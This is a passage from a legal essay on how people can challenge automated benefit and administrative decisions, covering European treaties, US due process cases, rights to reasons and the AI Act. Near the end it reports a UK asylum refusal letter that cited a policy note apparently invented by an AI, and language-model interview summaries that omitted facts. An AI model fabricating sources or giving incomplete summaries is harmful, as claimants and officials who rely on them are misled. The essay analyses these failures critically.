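But Article 14 provides remedies for violations of human rights, and wrongly refusing someone a benefit is not always such a violation. States must provide these remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require them. The drafters also let each state decide when a system's effect on human rights is significant and what "substantially informed" means, which gives governments considerable discretion to interpret the duty narrowly.

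Article 15 requires states to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people who interact with an AI system are notified that they are not dealing with a human. The drafters gave chatbots on government websites as an example. They wrote that the rule deals with direct interaction between a person and a system, so it would help less with a refusal letter. Irena might learn that a chatbot had answered her questions about the form but not that a model had refused her claim.

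Article 16 concerns the system more than the individual case. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, and must keep applying them while the system is in use. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, tests before first use. They could reveal errors that no claimant would notice. For example, a test on thousands of claims can show whether a model flags people with foreign surnames more often, which Irena cannot tell from her own refusal.

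Under Article 16, a state should have its own procedures for finding such problems. Sweden instead depended on journalists to notice them in the fraud model at Försäkringskassan. A state must also consider a moratorium or ban on uses that are incompatible with human rights, but each state decides which uses those are.

### Where human review appears

No article of the Framework Convention mentions human review. Article 8 requires "oversight", which refers to the supervision of systems, for example through audits or regulators. Amoroso, in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention*, distinguishes this from human oversight of individual decisions. A benefits office could be audited well and still have nobody who could reconsider an individual claim. The drafters encouraged states to include human oversight among their mechanisms but did not require it.

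Article 15 comes closer. Where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, states must ensure that the people affected have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights". The explanatory report says these "should, for instance, include human oversight", including human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the competence, training and authority to do the job. This is close to the test of meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR.

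These sentences have limited legal force, however. They are worded as advice ("should", "for instance"), and the report opens by stating that it does not provide an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The report on Convention 108+ has a higher status, because the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, endorsed it as part of the context for interpreting that treaty. But its commentary on Article 9 does not mention a human reviewer.

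The history of the text makes it harder to argue that Article 15 implies a right to human review. A first draft, from June 2022, listed human oversight among the procedural safeguards, but the final article omits it. It refers instead to guarantees "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", which the drafters took to mean those that already exist. If Irena's country already gives her a right to human review, Article 15 obliges it to keep that right effective when it introduces AI. If her country gives her no such right, the treaty probably doesn't either.

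### Ratifications

Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Moldova's ratification on 15 May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The November list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no further ratification of Convention 108+ or the Framework Convention.

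The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify on 28 October, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The treaty still needs three ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Even if all three arrived in December 2026, it would not enter into force until April 2027, because its final clauses set a waiting period of at least three months.

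Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the United States. No EU country has signed separately from the EU, so the missing member states will probably come from outside the EU.

### What a claimant could use in court

Once Convention 108+ is in force, a state that has ratified it must give effect to Article 9 in its own law. It must provide remedies, including a way to challenge a decision in court, and an independent data protection authority must deal with complaints. Whether Irena could rely on the treaty itself would depend on her country. Dutch courts can apply suitable treaty provisions directly, even when they conflict with a statute. In Britain, a treaty gives people no rights in court until Parliament writes it into domestic law.

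The drafters of the 1981 convention said that individuals could not derive rights from it directly. Later drafters left the question to each legal system. Article 9 has a fair chance of being applied directly where a country's constitution allows it, because it is worded as an individual right. But Irena would still face the exception for decisions authorised by law, and she could not take her case to an international court. A committee of the parties only evaluates how well states carry out the treaty.

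The Framework Convention would help Irena much less. Its articles address states, and phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for a judge to derive a definite right from them. A judge could use the treaty to interpret an unclear statute, and she could complain to a national authority. States are to settle disagreements about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state must report on its measures within two years of joining, and can leave at about three months' notice.

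The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention automated decisions, but it is in force, and people can invoke it before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after they have tried their national courts. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal in disputes about civil rights and obligations. The Court has long applied this to many disputes over social benefits. In *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), a woman had lost her sickness benefit. The president of an appeals board ruled against her without hearing her, based on medical experts' reports that she wasn't allowed to see. The Court found a breach of Article 6.

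The same objection would apply if an appeals board relied on a risk score that Irena could neither see nor answer. But Article 6 does not prevent software from making the first decision, generally as long as a court can later examine the facts and the law in full. A claimant may go months without the benefit before that happens, and many people with small claims never go to court.

Article 8 protects private life, including personal data. A state may interfere with it only if the interference has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. In 2020 a Dutch court relied on Article 8 when it ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The article is most useful against systems that combine large amounts of data to profile people. It would be harder to use against the program that compares 22 with 26, because Irena's complaint is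 about a wrong number rather than an intrusion into her life.

Article 13 requires an effective remedy before a national authority for anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated a convention right. Irena therefore has to connect the refusal to another right, such as the one in Article 8, and cannot rely on Article 13 merely because the refusal was wrong. The Court has also held that Article 13 does not oblige a state to let people challenge its statutes as such before a national authority. If a statute requires software to decide every claim and the national courts must apply that statute, Irena may have to take her case to Strasbourg. The state must comply with a judgment in her favour, but the Court cannot strike down the statute.

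## The right to be heard

American courts, unlike the Strasbourg court, can strike down a statute that takes away a benefit without fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process, and the Fourteenth forbids the states to do so. Neither amendment defines due process, but judges have long held that it includes a right to be heard. They have disagreed about how full the hearing must be and whether it must come before the government acts.

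### From Goldberg to Mathews

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. The city's procedure was generous compared with Robodebt's. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should end. The recipient then got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the case. But the recipient could address this official only in writing, and a hearing in person came after the payments had stopped.

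The Court held that the city had to hold the hearing before stopping payments. It treated welfare as something like property, because a person who meets the conditions has a legal right to it, and it pointed out that someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. The city therefore had to give its reasons in advance and let the recipient appear in person, present evidence, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide based only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons for the decision.

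The Court insisted on an oral hearing because many recipients could not write well, and because a letter does not let people adapt their argument to the official's apparent concerns. An online form with fixed fields has the same weakness. Irena could enter her two applications for March but might find no field for her father's illness. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions might do better. The Court did not specify that the impartial decision-maker must be human, since there was little reason to do so in 1970.

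If Irena lived in the United States, *Goldberg* might not protect her, because she is applying for a benefit, while the New Yorkers were already receiving one. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants also have a property interest in a benefit, although federal appeals courts have generally held that they do.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the majority had merely weighed the recipient's interest against the government's and that nothing indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be". He also expected governments to respond by investigating people longer before paying them.

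The balance shifted within six years with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which set the test that courts still use. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before the payments stopped and have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but a hearing decision typically took more than a year. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped.

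The Court disagreed. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so it assumed recipients would usually be less desperate than people on welfare. It also thought an oral hearing would add little to a decision based mainly on doctors' reports. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed, but the majority had designed its rule for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

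Under *Mathews*, a court considers the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards. It weighs these against the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguards.

### The test as a sum

The Supreme Court did not put figures on these factors, but they amount to a comparison of benefit and cost. If everyone gets a hearing, it is worth having when:

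error rate × share of errors a hearing corrects × harm per error > cost per hearing

Suppose an agency stops the benefits of 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly (all figures in this example are invented). Hearings would catch half of these errors. If each error does 3,000 dollars of harm, the hearings would prevent 1.5 million dollars of harm. Hearings for all 10,000 people would cost 1 million dollars, at 100 dollars each, so due process requires them.

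Now suppose the error rate is 1 per cent. The hearings still cost 1 million dollars, but they correct only 50 errors and prevent 150,000 dollars of harm, so the agency does not have to hold them. The break-even error rate is about 6.7 per cent. Under this test, people therefore get less procedure as decisions become more accurate, whether the improvement comes from better-trained officials or better software.

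The error rate therefore matters, and in *Mathews* the parties could not agree on it. Some of Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. Measured against all denials, the reversal rate was 12.2 per cent. The government subtracted the errors that the agency corrected fairly quickly on reconsideration, and arrived at 3.3 per cent. With the invented costs above, a hearing would pass the test at an error rate of 12.2 per cent but not at 3.3 per cent. None of these figures is a true error rate, because they omit mistakes that nobody appealed and some people won on appeal with new medical evidence. The Court called the statistics relevant but not controlling.

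*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agency that adopts AI without measuring its errors probably violates due process, because nobody can then apply the *Mathews* test. The argument is good, but no court has yet imposed a general duty to measure errors, and *Mathews* requires judges to give substantial weight to administrators' good-faith judgment that their procedures are fair.

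The harm per error is also an average, and some people lose far more. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. An automated system ended her benefits in 2009 because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

### When only those who object are heard

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* were both about hearings on request, which changes the calculation considerably. The agency with an error rate of 1 per cent has stopped the benefits of 100 people wrongly and 9,900 correctly. If half of the first group ask for a hearing, but only 2 per cent of the second, the agency holds 248 hearings. These cost 24,800 dollars and prevent 75,000 dollars of harm, about three times their cost, whereas hearings for everyone would cost far more than the harm they prevented.

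The saving depends on people knowing whether they have a good case. If the letters are so unclear that 5 per cent of each group ask for a hearing, the agency holds twice as many hearings and corrects only two or three errors.

| Error rate | Who is heard | Hearings | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | 10,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | Everyone | 10,000 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
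| 1% | Half of those wrongly cut off, 2% of the rest | 248 | $75,000 | $24,800 |
| 1% | 5% of both groups | 500 | $7,500 | $50,000 |

A hearing on request does not help people whose benefits were wrongly terminated but who never ask for one. It may also attract too many people without a good case. In *Mathews*, the Court feared that most people would request a hearing if benefits continued until then. In the example, 50 people with a good case request hearings. The hearings stop being worthwhile if more than 700 people without a good case also request them, even before counting the benefits paid in the meantime.

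### General rules and individual facts

The state does not owe anyone an individual hearing about a general rule. Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and a property owner complained that it had been given no hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court rejected the complaint, reasoning that when a rule affects a great many people, they have to protect themselves through politics. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which Denver had charged particular owners for paving a street and owed each of them a hearing because it had assessed them on individual grounds.

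Software mixes general rules with facts about individuals. A threshold of eight job applications a month applies to everyone, so Irena would probably have no right to a hearing on whether eight is sensible. She could dispute the 22 weeks on the register, because they are a fact about her. A risk score combines general weights with her own data. The political process is also a weak protection against a threshold that a programmer chose and no voter has heard of.

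*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) shows how far an agency can go in replacing judgment with rules. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, applied for disability benefits. The agency had published a table that combined age, education, work experience and physical ability, and showed for each combination whether suitable jobs existed. An official assessed what Campbell could still do, looked up the result and denied her claim. The Supreme Court upheld the use of the table because the number of jobs in the national economy does not depend on the individual claimant. The Court relied more on the Social Security Act than on the Constitution, but its reasoning would help an agency that wanted to put such a table into software.

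Campbell still had a hearing about her own abilities, and she could argue that the table did not fit her case. If an agency defined "reasonable efforts" as eight applications, it would remove the question on which Irena wants to be heard. Whether the agency may do so depends first on the statute. If parliament itself writes the number eight into the law, Irena has little basis for a due process challenge.

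In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), two Chicago students sued after their schools suspended them without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that the denial of due process was a wrong even if the suspensions were justified, but that the students could recover no more than one dollar for it without proof of actual injury.

Under the *Mathews* balancing test, a hearing that confirms a correct decision only adds to the state's burden. *Carey* is consistent with this because *Mathews* determines which procedure people in a given situation are entitled to, while under *Carey* the state cannot excuse denying them that procedure by showing that a particular person would have lost anyway. A benefits office that denied Irena a hearing could not defend itself by proving that its software was right about her, though damages of one dollar would do little to deter it. The idea behind *Carey* is close to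 the argument that procedure respects people's dignity.

### Algorithms before the courts

Claimants have used these doctrines to challenge software, with mixed results. According to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), they argue that flaws in a tool's design or execution deprive them of due process.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities in its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When many budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court in 2015 upheld an order protecting people from cuts that the state had not properly explained. In 2016 a district judge examined the formula itself. The state had discarded most of its original records as unreliable, and the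 judge found the resulting formula so poor that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. The plaintiffs proved this through a class action, with expert witnesses and access to the state's data, which a participant could hardly have done at a hearing about one budget.

Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their estimated effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The company kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The district conceded that it could not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that would mean recalculating everyone else's. A hearing would therefore have been of little use even to a teacher who found an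 error. The judge thought the company could keep its method secret, but said the district might have to abandon the policy. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing, among other things, a risk score from a program called COMPAS, whose developer would not disclose how it weighted its factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of due process, because Loomis could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to carry written warnings about the program's limits, and it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

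The court relied heavily on the fact that a human judge had made the decision. The warnings may help, but a judge who has seen a high score cannot easily tell how much it influenced the sentence. The EU's Court of Justice would have asked how strongly the judge drew on the score.

### MiDAS and the Bauserman case

From October 2013 until 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own. MiDAS compared claimants' records with data from their employers and treated differences as possible fraud. It created some of these differences itself by spreading a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter, including weeks when they had not worked. Robodebt did much the same with annual income. MiDAS then posted a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within ten days, it could find them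 guilty of fraud. The state demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

Ho and colleagues report that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud and had an error rate of 93 per cent. That rate comes from the agency's first review, which covered about 22,000 of the cases the software had decided alone. In August 2017, after reviewing the rest, the agency put the error rate at 85 per cent for the software alone and 44 per cent for cases involving an employee. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the employees helped.

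At any of these error rates, a hearing is easily justified under the *Mathews* test. The claimants had a right to appeal, but many missed the deadline because they had never seen the notice or could not tell from it what they were accused of doing.

The lawsuits had mixed results. In 2019 an appeals court allowed the due process claims in the federal case, *Cahoo*, to proceed. But the claimants' situations varied too much for a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. All four had received notices and could have appealed months or years before the state took any money. In 2023 the appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

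Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had seized, sued in the Michigan courts under the state constitution. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages over the violation he alleged, and let the case continue. The state then settled with the claimants for 20 million dollars, so no trial established whether MiDAS had violated due process, although Ho and colleagues write that the courts ultimately found a violation. The settlement also left other states without a clear rule about what they must do before they start using such a system.

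### Technological due process

Danielle Citron anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law requires notice and a hearing for individual decisions, and agencies must usually publish general rules in draft for public comment. Citron argued that software bypasses both procedures. It decides individual cases without a proper hearing, and programmers change the rules when they translate them into code, without telling the public. In Colorado, programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

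For individual decisions, Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each result, so that the agency can tell people what to dispute. She also proposed that hearing officers learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. For the rules that systems apply, she proposed that agencies publish their code, test it regularly, let outsiders take part, and leave decisions that require discretion to people.

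Citron also found a flaw in how courts apply *Mathews*. They compare the cost of a safeguard with its value in one type of case at one time, but a mistake in code repeats across cases. In the example above, a hearing that exposes one coding error behind 50 wrong terminations prevents 150,000 dollars of harm rather than 3,000. An expert's examination of the software may therefore cost less than the harm it prevents, even if it seems too expensive for a dispute over one person's benefits.

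This works only if the agency corrects the code after losing a case, but it can instead pay the one claimant who complained and leave the program unchanged. Gules-Guctas analysed 71 court cases over algorithms in disability, unemployment and food benefits, and traces the errors to flawed data, design choices and the limits of the systems. The same fault is therefore likely to affect many people. Ho and colleagues conclude that agencies should test systems before using them rather than wait for claimants to sue.

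An Arkansas case shows that the law on general rules can be the more effective of Citron's two routes. The state introduced an algorithm that cut many disabled people's hours of home care. In 2018 a state judge stopped it because the agency had not properly notified the public or invited comment before adopting it. The claimants did not have to prove that any individual result was wrong. However, a statute imposed the duty to notify the public and invite comment, and after *Bi-Metallic* the Constitution probably would not have done so.

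Testing and public comment would not guarantee anyone a hearing, and an agency can deny people a hearing without using any software. Ho and colleagues describe a Missouri food benefits office that refused people benefits for missing an interview, although it had so few staff that people could hardly get an interview. In 2024 a federal court also held this unlawful.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court has not yet decided how due process applies to automated decisions. In *Williams v. Reed* (2025), people in Alabama had sued over delays in the state's handling of their unemployment claims. The state's courts had told them to complete the agency's procedure before suing, even though they were suing over delays in that procedure. The Court rejected this requirement but did not rule on due process.

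In January 2026, a New York court held that the state had denied people due process by holding benefit hearings too late, according to *New Court Ruling is a Victory for People Who Receive SNAP* (2026), a statement by NCLEJ, a legal group on the claimants' side. Lawyers in *Goldberg* had already conceded that New York was missing its deadlines for hearings.

The most important recent case concerns Medicaid in Florida. The State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) explains that the same mainframe system has determined eligibility and generated termination letters for 35 years. After the pandemic, the state reviewed the eligibility of more than 4 million people. Within a year, 497,918 lost their coverage on income grounds and did not regain it in that time, as Washington County News (2026) reports from the judgment.

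The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describes a class of plaintiffs who had lost coverage because their income was supposedly too high. Their letters did not give the income the state had used or the limit it had applied. The plaintiffs had dropped their other claim, under the Medicaid statute, so the case rested on the Constitution alone. The court ruled in their favour on 6 January. It found that the letters "border on the incomprehensible", according to *Case Explainer*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026).

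Florida appealed and lost on 4 November. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, reports that even state employees sometimes could not tell from a letter whose coverage was ending or why. Before ending anyone's coverage over income, the state must now give the figures it used.

The ruling does not require Florida to replace its software, have an official check each result or show how often the system is wrong. But people who see their income in a letter can check it and ask for a hearing only if it is wrong. Oregon had addressed a similar problem in 2023 without a court order. After concerns that people did not understand its letters, it restored medical benefits to those it had found over the limits and paused further terminations until it had rewritten the letters.

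## The right to reasons

Florida lost the case over its Medicaid letters largely because they left out the income figures people needed to spot a mistake. Those figures are part of the reasons for a decision. The GDPR and Convention 108+ instead entitle people to an explanation of how the software reached its result, and even a good explanation may not tell them whether the refusal was lawful.

### One refused permit

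Suppose a housing act reserves permits to rent subsidised flats for people who expect to earn less than 30,000 euros in the coming year. Irena, who has lost her job and expects to earn far less, applies for one, but a machine-learning model trained on old applications rejects hers.

The city could send Irena a list of feature weights, numbers that show how strongly each piece of data influenced the result: 0.41 for income, 0.22 for years at her address, 0.18 for postcode. An expert might find the list useful, because the act does not mention postcodes and the model may be using them as a stand-in for ethnic origin. But Irena can do little with it, because it shows neither what income the city has on file for her nor what the act requires.

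Or the city could give her a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "had your income been lower, you would have received the permit". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such statements in 2017, partly because an organisation can produce them without disclosing its model. If the city adds that her income was 4,000 euros too high, Irena can work out that it used last year's hotel wages of 34,000 euros. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the city chooses which one to send. "Had you lived in another district" might also be true, and the city would have good reason to withhold it.

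A legal justification would read: "Section 4 limits permits to people whose expected income for the coming year is below 30,000 euros. Your income is 34,000 euros, according to your last tax return." Irena can see from this that the city used the wrong year, and she can appeal on that ground. A court can check the figure against the evidence, and the city's reading of Section 4 against the act, without knowing how the model works.

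A person therefore needs the legal justification to appeal, and a court needs it to review the decision. A counterfactual may help someone find an error, and weights mostly help auditors. But a legal justification can sound lawful and have nothing to do with what produced the result. This risk is greatest where the law leaves room for judgment. If the act also required "sufficient ties to the city", the letter could state that Irena's ties were too weak, which is hard to disprove, when the deciding factor was her postcode.

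### Reasons that a court can check

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to good administration, including "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". Under it, the EU's own institutions may not refuse someone without giving reasons, or give reasons too vague to check. The article does not bind national authorities, but the Court of Justice treats the duty as a general principle that they must respect when they apply EU law. That principle would not cover a decision on a permit under purely national housing law.

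The Court had explained the purpose of the duty in 1987, in a case about Heylens, a Belgian football coach. The French authorities refused to recognise his diploma and cited a committee's unfavourable opinion, which contained no reasons. The Court held that he had to be able to find out the reasons so that he could decide with full knowledge whether to go to court. A city that justifies a refusal with "the model gave you a low score" does much the same as the French authorities, because it cites an unfavourable assessment without the reasons for it.

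Italian judges have applied similar ideas to software. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that it placed thousands of teachers wrongly and moved some who had autistic children from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of a group of teachers. It accepted that authorities may use software, but held that the people affected and the judge must be able to fully know the rule it applies. The court wanted the "technical formula" explained in a way that citizens and judges can understand but, as Biber notes, did not demand the source code.

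In December 2019 the Council of State added that software companies cannot invoke confidentiality against this duty, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. An Italian authority therefore may not rely on a program whose rules it cannot or will not explain, and could not have kept a care-budget formula secret, as Idaho tried to do.

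The Dutch SyRI system combined government data about people and reported those who might be worth investigating for fraud. It did not itself refuse anyone a benefit. Activists and human rights organisations sued the state, which would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the district court in The Hague could not check the state's assurances about how the system worked. In February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation contained too little information about the system and therefore violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It declared the legislation non-binding.

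According to Biber, the court found that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, but left open whether it was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court also quoted official advice that an authority cannot properly justify its actions if it relies even partly on a system whose conclusions its staff do not understand. The judgment forbids secret risk profiling under such a vague statute, but the state can still use software to look for fraud, and a more detailed statute might be upheld.

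### Systems that revise their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators referred it to the Constitutional Council before it took effect. They argued that with self-learning software, the administration would apply rules it did not know.

In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law because of its safeguards, including a requirement that the authority control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm processed their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The law also forbids an authority to decide by algorithm alone if secrecy rules prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

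In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice set a similar limit in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The Ligue, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged Belgium's law on airline passenger data, which was based on an EU directive. Under the directive, software compares passengers with criteria set in advance to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Because the authorities must set the criteria in advance, they may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

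The Court also pointed out that such opaque systems may make it impossible to find out why the program flagged a passenger. That could deprive the passenger of the effective remedy in court that the Charter guarantees. The authorities need not reveal the criteria during their own procedure, but they must let the person understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the person sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria.

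Both rulings are narrower than they may seem, because their wording does not forbid models that stay fixed while in use. Agencies usually train and test a model, then leave it unchanged until the next version. But a fixed model with millions of parameters can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and what the Court said about remedies applies equally to it. The French ruling may also cause difficulties for agencies that rent a language model from a company. If the company replaces the model without the agency's approval, the agency can hardly claim to control the changes.

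### Dun & Bradstreet and trade secrets

An Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a case note on the dispute, points out that CK's credit score was in fact good. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at its assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

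On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

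The ruling interprets Article 15 of the GDPR, which also covers solely automated decisions by public authorities unless a law restricts the right. Irena could use Article 15 to find out how a different income would have affected the decision. Unlike the phone company, the city needs a legal ground for a refusal, but Article 15 doesn't require it to tell her what that ground was.

A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that a state may not decide the matter in advance in this way, which the data protection blog datenschutz notizen also discusses.

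Case-by-case weighing is a sensible compromise between a customer and a credit agency. It is less convincing when the state bought the software, because the state could have insisted on disclosure in the contract. The Italian rule, which gives the supplier's confidentiality no weight, seems better suited to public decisions.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits and services. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

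Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if an official made the decision, as long as the official based it on the system's output. The act does not define "main elements". If courts take the phrase to include the legal grounds, Article 86 will come close to a right to reasons. Like the Framework Convention, the act does not cover simple fixed-rule software.

It is hard to establish whether Article 86 already applies. Most of the act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the obligations for systems listed in Annex III until December 2027, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by FPF, a privacy think tank. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

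However, Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. An authority could argue that no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The authority probably has the better argument, so Irena should not count on Article 86 before December 2027. She may have to wait longer if the city's system is old. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by Kennedys, says that under the original proposal public authorities would still have until 2 August 2030 to bring their high-risk systems into line.

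### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could write Irena the letter she needs, with the section, the limit and the figure, but it could also get these wrong in a letter that is just as convincing.

In July 2026 a judge of the UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals, examined the Home Office's refusal to grant asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026) reports that the woman had fled a forced marriage and feared that her husband would kill her. The refusal letter relied on a July 2021 country policy note that supposedly showed that Morocco offered women in her position enough protection. The Law Platform reports that neither public records nor the Home Office's own country policy team could confirm that the note existed. The judge concluded that it appeared never to have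 existed.

The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works reports that the judge saw signs of AI-generated text in the letter and thought an AI had probably invented the reference. The judge did not treat this as proven, but warned that it would be an extremely serious failing if confirmed.

The duty to give reasons helped somewhat here, because the letter cited a document that a judge could look for. Nobody could have checked a bare score this way. But the false reference apparently went unnoticed until the case reached the Upper Tribunal. The tribunal has warned lawyers, in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, that language models may cite sources that do not exist. Lawyers who submit such citations risk disciplinary proceedings, but officials who sign refusal letters have no comparable regulator.

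The Home Office uses language models in asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* describes one tool that summarises interviews and another that answers caseworkers' questions about country policy. The Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses these tools. In a pilot, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. After the full launch, specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 per cent) failed. Claimants may correct the interview record, but they never see the summary.

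An official may write an honest and careful refusal based on a summary that omits the decisive fact. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, stresses caseworkers' duty to consider all the relevant evidence, including the applicant's testimony. In *Tickner v Chapman*, Australian judges similarly held that relying on a summary was not enough for a minister who had to consider what people had written about a sacred site. Pasquale (2025) applies the case to AI in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*. He accepts that a minister need not read every page of a huge file, but expects a human to consider the main arguments directly.

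Pasquale also discusses a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to use a language model to draft appeal rulings based on hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would check and sign each ruling, and the work would take five minutes instead of three hours. A referee could hardly compare a ruling with the transcript of a long hearing in five minutes. Nevada's courts cannot replace the referee's judgment with their own, so they might be unable to correct a factual error that the model made and the referee overlooked.

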